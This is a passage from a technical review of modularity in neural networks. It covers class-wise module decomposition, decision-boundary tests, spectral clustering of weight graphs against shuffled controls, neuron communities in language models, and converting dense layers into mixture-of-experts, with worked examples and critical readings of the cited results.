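Ngo and colleagues' method, MODA, applies the same idea directly to activations, so it needs no mask generators. Suppose three neurons have activations of 3, 1 and 0 on a cat and 0, 1 and 3 on a lorry. The cosine similarity is 1/10, close to the target of 0 for different classes, but the middle neuron is active on both and would join both modules. MODA therefore also penalises the total activation, which pushes weak activations like this one to zero. After training, a neuron joins a class's module if it is active on at least 90%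 of that class's training photographs.

Networks trained with MODA averaged 83.7% accuracy across 15 combinations of network and dataset, compared with 83.9% for ordinary training and 63.0% for MwT. MODA took 33% longer than ordinary training, and MwT took 79% longer. A network can therefore become much more separable with almost no loss of accuracy, so good classification doesn't require the heavy sharing found in ordinary networks.

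The separation was uneven. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, two modules shared more than 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in each of the last three. Ngo and colleagues attribute this to early layers detecting edges and textures, which every class needs. The results also varied considerably between networks:

| Network trained with MODA | Size of one module | Weights shared by two modules | Shared weights as a share of both modules combined |
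|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 100 small-photograph classes | 5.9% | 3.4% | 40% |
| VGG16, 100 dog breeds | 7.9% | 7.4% | 88% |
| ResNet18, 10 small-photograph classes | 8.1% | 5.5% | 51% |
| ResNet18, 100 dog breeds | 99.1% | 99.1% | 100% |

On the dog breeds, ResNet18 did not separate at all, and on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes its modules kept 98.2% of the weights. VGG16's modules for the dog breeds are nearly identical, since each is 7.9% of the network and two of them share 7.4% of the network. Ngo and colleagues report overlap as a share of the whole network, which makes small modules look separate even when they share most of their weights.

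The heavy overlap in ordinary networks suggests that they don't assign a large, separate group of kernels to each class. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that neurons for different academic subjects were not very selective in language models. However, the amount of overlap also depends on the method. Yes-or-no detectors need evidence about rival classes, and a rule that keeps every active neuron will keep many that hardly matter. Kingetsu and colleagues' small masks overlapped by only 14% in an ordinarily trained network when no penalty encouraged overlap.

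MODA's modules come from a network that MODA trained. A developer who wants replaceable parts can use that network. But its separate late layers are no evidence that an ordinarily trained network, even one with similar accuracy, has them.

### A test near the decision boundary

Reuse studies judge a set of modules mainly by accuracy on ordinary test data, which can hide many changed decisions. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a stricter standard based on inputs for which the original network's decision is close. They measure closeness by the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. If a network gives three classes scores of 4.1, 3.9 and 1.0, the margin is 0.2, and a small change in the input could change the answer. Such an input is near the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another.

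A set of modules passes if it meets three conditions:

- On the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins, the combined modules disagree with the original network at most 10% of the time.
- No two modules have an overlap above 0.5, measured by the Jaccard index.
- Every module is at least 30% smaller than the original.

The overlap limit rules out an easy way of preserving decisions, which is to copy the whole network once per class. Lee and colleagues also add a correction to the measured disagreement, because it comes from a limited sample:

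correction = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × number of inputs))

This is 0.0115 for about 14,000 inputs. It accounts for sampling error at 95% confidence, but not for the possibility that a small margin is a poor guide to how close an input is to the boundary.

To build the modules, Lee and colleagues freeze the network and train one mask per class over whole neurons or channels, aiming to remove half of them. The training data includes inputs almost exactly on the boundary between classes. To make these, they alter an input until the predicted class changes, then repeatedly halve the distance between two versions that the network classifies differently.

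A small version of BERT was tested on two text datasets. DBPedia-14 contains descriptions in 14 categories, and AG News contains news stories in four.

| Dataset | Disagreement | With correction (limit 0.1) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) | Smallest reduction (minimum 0.3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | 0.0521 | 0.0636 | 0.3629 | 0.5 | Pass |
| AG News | 0.2125 | 0.2473 | 0.3950 | 0.5 | Fail |

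Passing the standard is an achievement for reuse, since the combined modules kept about 95% of the original's decisions on difficult inputs. Individual modules were less reliable, but the standard applies only to the combined classifier, in which accurate modules can make up for bad ones. The worst module on DBPedia-14 gave a different decision from the original on 50.72% of its difficult inputs, so anyone reusing it alone would have little reason to trust it.

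The low overlap is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it appears. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of its neurons and together contain three quarters, so their overlap is 0.33. The largest overlap on DBPedia-14 was only slightly higher, and random masks would easily stay below the limit of 0.5. Two masks for the same class might also overlap this little if their training started differently. Bhaskar and colleagues found sizeable differences between masks for a single behaviour. Lee and colleagues don't report how much repeated masks for one class overlap, so it is unclear how much of the separation is due to the classes.

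Other ways of choosing the parts show why both fidelity and overlap matter. All of these results are for the same network on DBPedia-14, with half of it removed:

| Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned masks, all neurons equal at the start | 0.0521 | 0.3629 |
| Learned masks, neurons with large weights favoured at the start | 0.1272 | 0.9223 |
| Wanda, single weights | 0.0097 | 0.9940 |
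| Wanda, whole neurons | 0.3795 | 0.9885 |
| Neurons whose activity is most informative about the labels | 0.3491 | 0.8668 |

Wanda, which ranks weights by their size and the size of their inputs, preserved the original network's decisions best when it removed single weights, so its modules would look like the best set if judged by accuracy alone. But it kept almost the same weights for every class, which made the 14 modules nearly identical.

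The first two rows differ only in the starting mask, yet the overlap rises from 0.3629 to 0.9223. This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' description of decomposability as a property of the trained network, independent of the procedure. If a network counts as decomposable whenever a suitable set of modules exists, then finding one such set is enough, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out, because a different starting mask or a smaller reduction might have worked.

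Lee and colleagues also claim that language transformers largely preserve their decisions when cut into modules, while vision networks often do not. The claim about language rests on two datasets, both tested with the same small model, which passed on only one. Their summary by architecture lists BERT as passing and omits the failure on AG News. They acknowledge that the two datasets differ in subject matter and vocabulary as well as in the number of classes, so they can't say why the results differed.

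For vision, Lee and colleagues tested ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, a transformer for images, on CIFAR-10. Both failed in every configuration. Masks over whole channels or neurons changed too many decisions, and masks over single weights preserved decisions only when the modules were almost identical. The paper doesn't report how many decisions changed. GradSplitter's results on ordinary VGG16 show the same pattern, with high accuracy but about 89% overlap between modules.

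Lee and colleagues conclude that vision networks spread the information about each class over many shared features. They may be right, but the test was also harder for ResNet than for BERT. ResNet adds the output of earlier layers to that of later ones, so its masks had to remove matching channels from all the layers involved, while BERT's masks could treat each layer separately. VGG16 is also a convolutional network, yet after MODA training its modules for CIFAR-10 overlapped by only about 35% on average, and accuracy stayed close to normal. The difficulty of separating classes in vision networks may therefore come more from how people usually train them than from their architecture, although Ngo and colleagues did not check how often MODA's modules change decisions on inputs near the decision boundary.

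## Grouping neurons by clustering the graph of weights

The modules in the previous section follow a division that a person chose in advance, whereas clustering looks for one in the network's connections. If some neurons are strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the rest, an algorithm can find the group without any information about what it does, but it is difficult to find out whether the group means anything. Researchers mostly cluster neurons to study a network, though some also do it to build separately activated experts.

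### From weights to groups

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treat a network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Each neuron is a node, and an edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers if the weight between them isn't zero. The strength of the edge is the absolute value of that weight. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the kernel that connects two channels.

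A good grouping keeps the strong edges inside the groups. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how far a grouping fails to do this:

n-cut = sum over all groups of (strength of edges leaving the group / total strength of edges at the group's neurons)

The total in the denominator counts each edge inside the group twice, once for each end. Dividing by this total prevents an algorithm from getting a low score just by splitting off a neuron that has few connections.

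Here is a network with two neurons in each of two layers:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The best two-way grouping puts A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. The edges between the groups have a total strength of 0.2. Each neuron's edges add up to 1, so each group has a total of 2, and the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2.

Suppose the same four weights are arranged differently, with 0.9 and 0.9 in the first row and 0.1 and 0.1 in the second. A1 now connects strongly to both B1 and B2, so no grouping works well. The best grouping separates A2 from the other three neurons, which gives 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/3.8, or about 1.05.

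A large network has far too many possible groupings to check. Spectral clustering finds a good one approximately, using a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − A

A contains the strength of the edge between every pair of neurons, and D has each neuron's total edge strength on its diagonal. If u is a list with one number per neuron, then:

uᵀLu = sum over all edges of strength × (uᵢ − uⱼ)²

This sum is small when neurons that are strongly connected to each other have similar numbers. The algorithm divides each row of L by the corresponding neuron's total strength and calculates the eigenvectors of the result. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues make the sum smallest relative to their own size.

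The first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so it doesn't help group them. In the original example, the second eigenvector gives 1 to A1 and B1 and −1 to A2 and B2, which matches the best grouping. Its eigenvalue is 0.2, the same as the n-cut. To find k groups, the algorithm takes the first k eigenvectors, describes each neuron by its k numbers, and groups neurons with similar numbers.

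### Comparing a network with its shuffles

Any network with uneven weights has some groupings that are better than others, so a low n-cut alone isn't evidence of learned structure. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer's matrix and cluster the network again. Shuffling keeps each layer's weights, including the zeros, but changes which neurons they connect. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged.

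The four weights in the example have six possible arrangements. Two of them give an n-cut of 0.2 and four give 1.05, so a third of all shuffles do as well as the original. Shuffling the weights can't provide evidence of structure in a network that small, though it can in one with hundreds of thousands of weights.

An early version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which two later papers have superseded, compared each network with 320 shuffles. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and gradual pruning during further training removed 90% of their weights. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a grey, shrunken version of CIFAR-10. Some of the networks were trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step. This is how many of the ten networks in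 each condition had a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles, with four groups:

| Dataset | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 9 |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were harder to divide than all of their shuffled versions. They classified only about 42% of test images correctly, but poor accuracy can't fully explain this, because the networks with dropout were no more accurate.

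Suppose we pick a group at random and follow a connection from one of its neurons, choosing stronger connections more often. The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the probability of ending up outside the group. For MNIST networks, this probability was 50% without dropout and 46% with it, compared with 51% for the shuffled versions of both. The trained networks were reliably easier to divide, but not by much, and the 2020 paper describes them as still rather monolithic.

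Filan and colleagues' later experiments used 12 groups and 50 shuffles, and measured the networks before pruning too. These are their averages for five MNIST networks in each condition:

| Training | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 |
| Dropout, before pruning | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 |
| Ordinary, after pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 |
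| Dropout, after pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 |
| Penalty on absolute weights, after pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 |

The dense networks already had some of this structure, but pruning and the training that went with it more than doubled the gap between the networks and their shuffled versions. Describing the clusters found in a pruned network as parts of the original would therefore overstate how much of this structure the original had.

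Both the pattern of remaining connections and their strengths made the trained networks easier to divide into clusters. When Filan and colleagues shuffled only the nonzero weights, which keeps the pattern of connections, the networks were harder to divide than the trained ones but easier to divide than fully shuffled ones.

With only two groups, however, none of the 40 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks was significantly easier to divide than versions of it with shuffled weights. This may be because the best two-way cut separates the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change the strength of such a cut, so the test would show no difference.

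Convolutional networks gave less consistent results. After pruning, none of the small ones trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was easier to divide than all its shuffles. The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually were if they had dropout and pruning, but not if they lacked dropout. Filan and colleagues also tested six published ImageNet classifiers without pruning them, and all six were significantly easier to divide than their shuffles. The effect could still be tiny, as with ResNet-50, whose n-cut of 4.125 was 1.4% below its shuffles' average of 4.185. That difference counts as significant because the shuffles' n-cuts hardly varied.

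### Whether clusters reflect separate tasks

Clusters may form because different parts of a network compute different things. Filan and colleagues tested this with images that show two digits side by side. In one version, the label was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process each half separately and combine the results. In the other, both halves showed the same digit. After pruning, the average gap between a network and its shuffles was 0.72 for the sums and 0.11 for the matching digits. The contrast was much weaker with pictures of clothing, where the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35.

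Another experiment mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. If separate regions of the network handled the two kinds of image, one would expect the mixture to produce a lower n-cut than either dataset alone, but its n-cut fell between theirs.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from networks trained on random images with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, the networks were no easier to divide after pruning than their shuffles, so training by itself doesn't produce clusters. But when Filan and colleagues used only 3,000 images and no dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels and were easier to divide than their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffles, which is about as large a gap as on real digits. Random labels have no natural subtasks, so clusters can appear in the weights of a network that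 has no meaningful division of labour to learn.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph uses absolute values, so it treats a weight of −0.9 like a weight of 0.9. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and feed a third neuron with weights of 0.9 and −0.9. Their contributions cancel, but the graph has two strong edges, and a clustering algorithm would probably put all three neurons in one group. The graph also contains no information about activations, so a neuron that is never active can still have strong edges.

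Rescaling is another problem. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant it adds to its input) by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the graph but not the function the network computes. For example, if the first small network is given a third layer, C1 and C2, connected to B1 and B2 with the same weights as before, the best grouping is A1, B1 and C1 against A2, B2 and C2, with an n-cut of 0.2. Rescaling B1 in this way raises the best n-cut to 0.30 and moves C1 into the other group, although C1 still gets most of its input from B1. Neither grouping is a more correct description of the function.

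Shuffling doesn't solve this problem, because it also changes each neuron's total edge strength. In the first example, every neuron had a total of 1, but after the shuffle A1 had 1.8 and A2 had 0.2. A trained network might differ from its shuffles partly because of how strength is spread across neurons. A stricter control would rearrange the weights while keeping every neuron's total the same.

### Training a network to have clusters

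Filan and colleagues also tried to make networks easier to divide. One method penalises the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, since low values mean the network has good cuts. Training could lower this penalty just by rescaling neurons, so after every step they reset each hidden neuron's incoming weights to a fixed overall size and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate.

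Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks trained on shrunken images of digits, with ten networks in each condition. After pruning, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles rose from four to seven. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, accuracy hardly changed and the n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but the average for the shuffles fell further, to 8.14. They say the penalty made networks more clusterable relative to their shuffles, but this was true only after pruning.

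The other method acts only before training. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies the initial weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6. After pruning, MNIST networks initialized this way had an average n-cut of 5.75 and a test accuracy of 98.3%, compared with 8.88 and 98.4% for ordinary networks. The method had little effect on convolutional networks.

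The tags were random and had nothing to do with digits, yet they made the trained networks much easier to divide. A low n-cut therefore isn't evidence that the groups learned different functions during training, although they may have.

### Whether the clusters do anything

As a first test, the 2020 paper removed groups of neurons from one network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Removing some of the groups reduced accuracy more than removing any of 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. The paper also removed groups in pairs. If removing an early group no longer mattered once a later group was gone, the paper concluded that the early group sends its information to the later one. But two groups that work in parallel could give the same result if the network needs both for a correct answer, because removing either one would already cause the error.

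Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran a more systematic test in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They clustered neurons using either the weights or the correlations between activations, and split every cluster by layer. To measure each piece's importance, they removed it and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

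They summarised the results in two ways. The Fisher statistic is high when unusually many clusters rank near the top of their comparison groups, and would be about 0.98 by chance. The effect measure compares the average cluster with the average random group, and equals 1 when there is no difference. These are the results for importance when the clusters came from the weights of the whole network:

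| Network | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

In VGG-16, removing a cluster did roughly 50% more damage than removing a random group. In the CIFAR-10 network, removing a typical cluster did only about half as much damage as removing a random group, although unusually many clusters were very important. The Fisher statistic can be high in such a case because it gives most weight to the top-ranked clusters. Hod and colleagues count this as a success, since they want to screen a network for groups worth studying. But a high statistic is weak evidence that the network as a whole consists of meaningful clusters.

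Importance also doesn't show that a group has one particular job. Hod and colleagues came closest to the removal tests for separate abilities when they checked whether removing a cluster harmed some image classes much more than others. The harm was rarely more uneven than when they removed a random group, and in VGG-16 it was more even. This fits the evidence from the previous section that ordinary image classifiers don't have a separate module for each class.

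Hod and colleagues did find a different kind of coherence. For each group of neurons, they used gradient descent to create an image that maximized the neurons' total activation. Clusters usually reached higher totals than random groups, which suggests that their neurons respond to related visual features. This is partly to be expected for clusters based on correlated activations, because neurons that tend to be active together should be easy to activate with one image. But in the large ImageNet networks, clusters based only on weights also beat random groups, by 4% to 10% on the effect measure. That is better evidence that the graph of weights contains some information about function.

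### Grouping by inputs or by outputs

Neurons can be similar because they respond to the same inputs or because they have the same effect on the output. These two criteria can produce different groups, as in the four-neuron classifier of cats, dogs and lorries from the previous section. Neuron 1 is active on cats and dogs, and neuron 4 on lorries, so one is active exactly when the other isn't. If similarity means the absolute correlation between activations, they are the most similar pair. Neuron 2 detects cats and neuron 3 detects dogs, and each raises one of those two scores and lowers the other. If similarity means affecting the same outputs, regardless of sign, neurons 2 and 3 are the most similar pair, while neurons 1 and 4 affect none of the same outputs.

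Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how much this matters in 249 small networks trained on MNIST. They compared eight measures of similarity. Four were "upstream" measures, based on how neurons respond to inputs, and four were "downstream" measures, based on how neurons affect the output or the loss. They then chose the groups that maximised modularity, a score from network science:

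Q = share of total similarity inside groups − share expected from each neuron's total

In the first small example, with edge strength as the similarity, 90% of the strength is inside the two groups. We would expect half by chance, so Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

Clusters from different upstream measures mostly agreed, as did clusters from different downstream measures, but upstream and downstream clusters agreed little with each other. Lange and colleagues had expected all the measures to give similar results. Untrained networks showed the same disagreement, and training reduced it only slightly. A single set of clusters therefore can't be taken as the network's natural parts, because an equally reasonable definition of similarity may produce a different set.

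They also found that dropout increased modularity more than any other kind of regularisation they tried, although they had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The likely reason is that neurons within a cluster had become near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another when dropout switched it off. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout made weights easier to cluster in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, those clusters are partly sets of spare copies, quite unlike modules in the engineering sense.

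### Communities in language models

Filan and colleagues studied only image classifiers. Their graph doesn't transfer easily to a transformer, because neurons there write to the residual stream, which leaves no obvious set of edges between neighbouring layers. Recent work on language models also finds groups automatically, but it has mostly clustered other kinds of graph and doesn't establish that the models' weights are easier to divide than shuffled ones.

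*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) clusters the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, linking heads by the communication channels selected between them. The largest connected part of the graph has 133 heads and splits into five communities, with a modularity of 0.283. Repeating the clustering with other random seeds gave fairly similar communities, and all five induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, were in the same community every time. This consistency is encouraging, but the modularity score needs to be compared with scores for rewired versions of the same graph, because an algorithm that searches for the best grouping also finds some modularity in random graphs. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) and *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) also look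 for modules in language models.

The largest test of what such groups do comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million prompts and scored each MLP neuron at the last token:

score = |activation × gradient of the log probability of the predicted token|

Each neuron's score estimates how much it affects the prediction. Only the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer were kept. The graph linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the graph into communities at six levels of detail.

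One community has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". On random prompts that end in "an", zeroing those six neurons changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only 10 of the 86,016 neurons in those layers (these six, plus four that are important on a large share of all prompts) changed the prediction by just 0.053. Other communities handle tasks such as closing brackets, copying names and adding numbers.

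Shilov and colleagues counted a prompt as explained if, in at least one layer, a community of at most 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient for the MLP's contribution. Of the new prompts, 10.3% met this standard, and only 3.3% had a community that worked across at least 12 layers at once. These tests left attention and all the other layers intact, so the communities only partly explain even the prompts that met the standard.

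A control experiment swapped neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers. In a smaller run, these shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Most of the share explained therefore depends on which neurons are grouped together.

Removing any one of the six neurons in the "an" community made almost no difference, and one neuron alone had most of the effect of all six. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", and it resembles the near-copies that Lange and colleagues found. Not every community is this redundant. In one that copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

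The choice between inputs and outputs mattered here too. When Shilov and colleagues scored neurons by activation alone, the communities explained only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than shuffled communities did. They outperformed the shuffled ones once the score also included the gradient, which measures a neuron's effect on the output. The test measures effects on the output, so it favours groups chosen that way. Groups based on activation might still describe well what the neurons respond to.

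Each clustering also puts a neuron in only one community, although the neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Combining the six levels of detail allows some overlap and raised coverage from 5.7% for the best single level to 10.3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest allowing overlapping communities directly. They also warn that their method can miss groups whose behaviour is rare in the data, so some of the remaining 90% of prompts may also depend on small groups of neurons.

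## Converting feed-forward layers into separately activated experts

Grouping neurons can also make a network cheaper to run, provided the network can skip the groups it doesn't need, as a mixture-of-experts layer does. Its router scores every expert for the current token and runs only the highest-scoring ones. As *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes, the layer then adds up their outputs:

output = sum over the chosen experts i of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

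Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Many such models are trained with experts from the start. Researchers can also split the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model into experts, but it is unclear whether those experts were already distinct parts of the model.

### Splitting a trained layer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, started from the observation that few neurons in a trained transformer are active on any one input. They studied T5, a family of Google language models with ReLU neurons. In a fine-tuned T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons. An inactive ReLU neuron adds nothing to the layer's output, so skipping it causes no error. The researchers split each feed-forward layer into experts of 32 neurons, 128 per layer in T5-Large, to avoid deciding whether to skip each neuron separately.

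An expert saves the most work if its neurons tend to be active on the same inputs. One way to find such neurons is to cluster them by their incoming weights, since neurons with similar weights respond to similar inputs. The other is to run the model on training examples and score every pair of neurons in a layer:

co-activation(n, m) = sum of hₙ × hₘ over the inputs on which both are active

A graph-partitioning algorithm then divides the neurons into equal-sized groups, chosen to keep co-activation between groups low. Unlike the graphs of weights in the previous section, this graph links neurons within one layer and depends on the data.

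Here is an invented layer with four neurons, to be split into two experts:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 3 have a co-activation of 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8, neurons 2 and 4 have 2, neurons 1 and 2 have 1, and the other pairs have 0. The best split therefore puts neurons 1 and 3 in one expert and neurons 2 and 4 in the other. Running one expert per token then reproduces the layer exactly on tokens A, B and C. On token D each expert has one active neuron, so running only one expert loses part of the output.

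The router has to choose experts before the layer computes its activations. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network for each layer to predict the sum of the positive activations in each expert, then ran only the experts with the highest predicted sums. They left the original weights unchanged, so running every expert would give exactly the original output.

The converted T5 models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward weights for each input. Using 25% of the neurons halved the model's total arithmetic and made it run about twice as fast on a CPU, but only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU.

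The method relies on activations that are exactly zero, which BERT's activation function doesn't produce. That function was therefore replaced with ReLU, and the model was trained for another 400 steps before being split, so the experts come from an altered version of BERT.

### Comparing the experts with random groups

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the preserved performance that trained transformers contain functional partitions, but their own comparison with random groups of equal size weakens that argument. The full T5-Large model scored 81.3% on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. These are its accuracies with 20% of the neurons in use.

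| How the router chooses | Random groups | Groups with similar weights | Groups active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true activations | 80.0% | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| With a trained network | 75.0% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| From each group's average weights | 56.7% | 63.6% | 71.0% |
| From the weights of one neuron per group | 29.2% | 41.8% | 54.7% |

A router that uses the true activations saves no computation, but it shows how good the groups are when routing is perfect. With this router, random groups lose only 1.3 points. If 3% of the neurons are active, a random group of 32 contains about one of them, and the best fifth of such groups would contain only about half of all the active neurons. The model evidently doesn't need all its active neurons for this test, so high accuracy after conversion is weak evidence that the experts are meaningful parts.

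The bottom row is better evidence because the router there evaluates each group by one randomly chosen neuron, which works far better if neurons in the same group tend to be active together. The neurons were grouped using training examples, but the accuracies come from separate examples, so the co-activation is a regularity in the fine-tuned model rather than an accident of the examples used for grouping.

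Neurons that are active together may still lack a recognisable function. In a converted T5-Small, the router chose some experts for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. The inputs that reached a rarely used expert resembled one another more than they resembled other experts' inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these experts may serve specific domains or tasks, but did not identify any. A router that selects by input would probably send similar inputs to the same expert whatever the expert's function.

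### Looking for functions in the experts

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for functions more directly. They used MoEfication only to label each T5 neuron as belonging to one of 16 experts in its layer, and left the model unchanged.

They gave the model 576 yes-or-no problems in three categories: 529 about which of two senses a word has, 39 about whether a stated fact is true, and 8 from language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each problem, they marked the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activations best predicted the answer. An expert counted as functional for a category if it contained significantly more marked neurons than expected by chance.

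| Share of groups that count as functional | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained T5, MoEfication experts | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

The comparison with random groups matters because the significance test treats the problems as independent. A neuron that predicts one word's sense may also predict many others', so a random group with a few such neurons can pass the test. For word senses, the experts are only modestly better than random groups. The much larger differences for facts and tasks are good evidence that neurons useful for these categories are concentrated in certain experts of the original model.

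Zhang and colleagues also tested Switch Transformer, a similar model that had experts throughout training. Its shares were 35.4%, 26.0% and 21.9%, so the dense model came close to it on word senses and facts but not on tasks.

The categories are very broad, however. An expert for "facts" contains many neurons that help tell true statements from false ones, but it doesn't necessarily store any particular kind of fact. Some neurons were also useful for problems from more than one category.

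To test whether the experts matter, Zhang and colleagues split each layer into 96 experts and ranked them by how well their neurons predicted the answers in four language tasks. Adding random noise to the top 10% of experts in the last four layers lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Disturbing more than 6% of the experts did more damage than disturbing the same number of top-ranked individual neurons. They infer that the neurons within an expert cooperate.

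That experiment shows that the experts are important but not that they are separate modules. The ranking combined four tasks, and the noise also damaged five tasks not used in the ranking. A damage matrix for the individual tasks would test for separate functions. The controls were individual neurons, so the result doesn't show how much damage adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen experts would have done.

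Zhang and colleagues also trained T5 from scratch and applied the final model's groups to earlier versions of it. For each problem, they ranked the experts by how well each one predicted the answers. These rankings became fairly stable after about 15% of training, whereas rankings of single neurons took about 75%. Random groups of neurons also settled more slowly than the experts, so the smaller fluctuations that come from averaging over many neurons do not fully explain the difference. This supports their view that training first establishes a coarse division of labour and then refines individual neurons.

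### Using the experts during fine-tuning

If a dense model already has useful groups of neurons, activating them separately might help it learn new tasks. In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) clustered neurons by their incoming weights and used each group's average weights as its router, so the conversion added no parameters. They then fine-tuned the models, mostly by training small additions to the attention layers while keeping the feed-forward weights fixed.

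BERT-Large's average score on eight language tasks rose from 84.35 with ordinary fine-tuning to 85.09 with experts, and GPT2-XL's rose from 84.61 to 85.45. On BERT-Large, experts made from random groups of neurons scored 0.11 points below ordinary fine-tuning, while those made from clustered groups scored above it. The grouping therefore seems to matter, although these are small differences from three runs.

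The benefit came from how the experts changed training. When Qiu and colleagues merged the experts back into ordinary layers after fine-tuning, the scores hardly changed. When they fine-tuned the dense model normally and split it only afterwards, the average score did not improve. They suggest that switching off some neurons during training prevents them from interfering with the new task. If so, the groups help the model learn, but this does not show that the finished model computes its answers in separate parts.

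They also report that different tasks use different experts. Expert 19, for example, is active mainly on QQP and MNLI, and rarely on MRPC and RTE. But QQP and MRPC both test whether two texts mean the same thing, while MNLI and RTE both test whether one text follows from another. An expert specialised in either skill would probably be active on both tasks that need it, so Expert 19 may respond to something else about the texts, such as their style or subject.

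### Conversions that change the weights

Many later conversion methods are designed to reduce computation, and they train the network further to recover lost accuracy. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes several. *MoEBERT* (2022) divides BERT's neurons into experts, then trains the converted model to match the dense model layer by layer. D2DMoE first trains the dense model to have sparser activations, then groups its neurons into experts and runs a variable number of them per token. ToMoE prunes different parts of the model for different inputs and fine-tunes the result.

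The survey says that ToMoE exposes experts "implicitly present" in the dense network. Speed and recovered accuracy can't establish that the experts were already there, because MoEfication kept most of its accuracy even when neurons were grouped at random. Further training can also give an expert a function it didn't have before. Even matching the original network layer by layer doesn't determine how a student divides the work among experts within a layer.

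Work from 2026 has concentrated on better ways to assign neurons:

- *ExpertWeaver* (2026) puts the most active neurons in a shared expert that always runs and clusters the rest by their activation patterns. It builds the router from the original weights without training.
- *DOT-MoE* (2026) criticises such rules as heuristics. It treats the assignment as an optimal-transport problem, which means distributing neurons among experts of limited capacity at the lowest total cost, and solves it with gradient descent.
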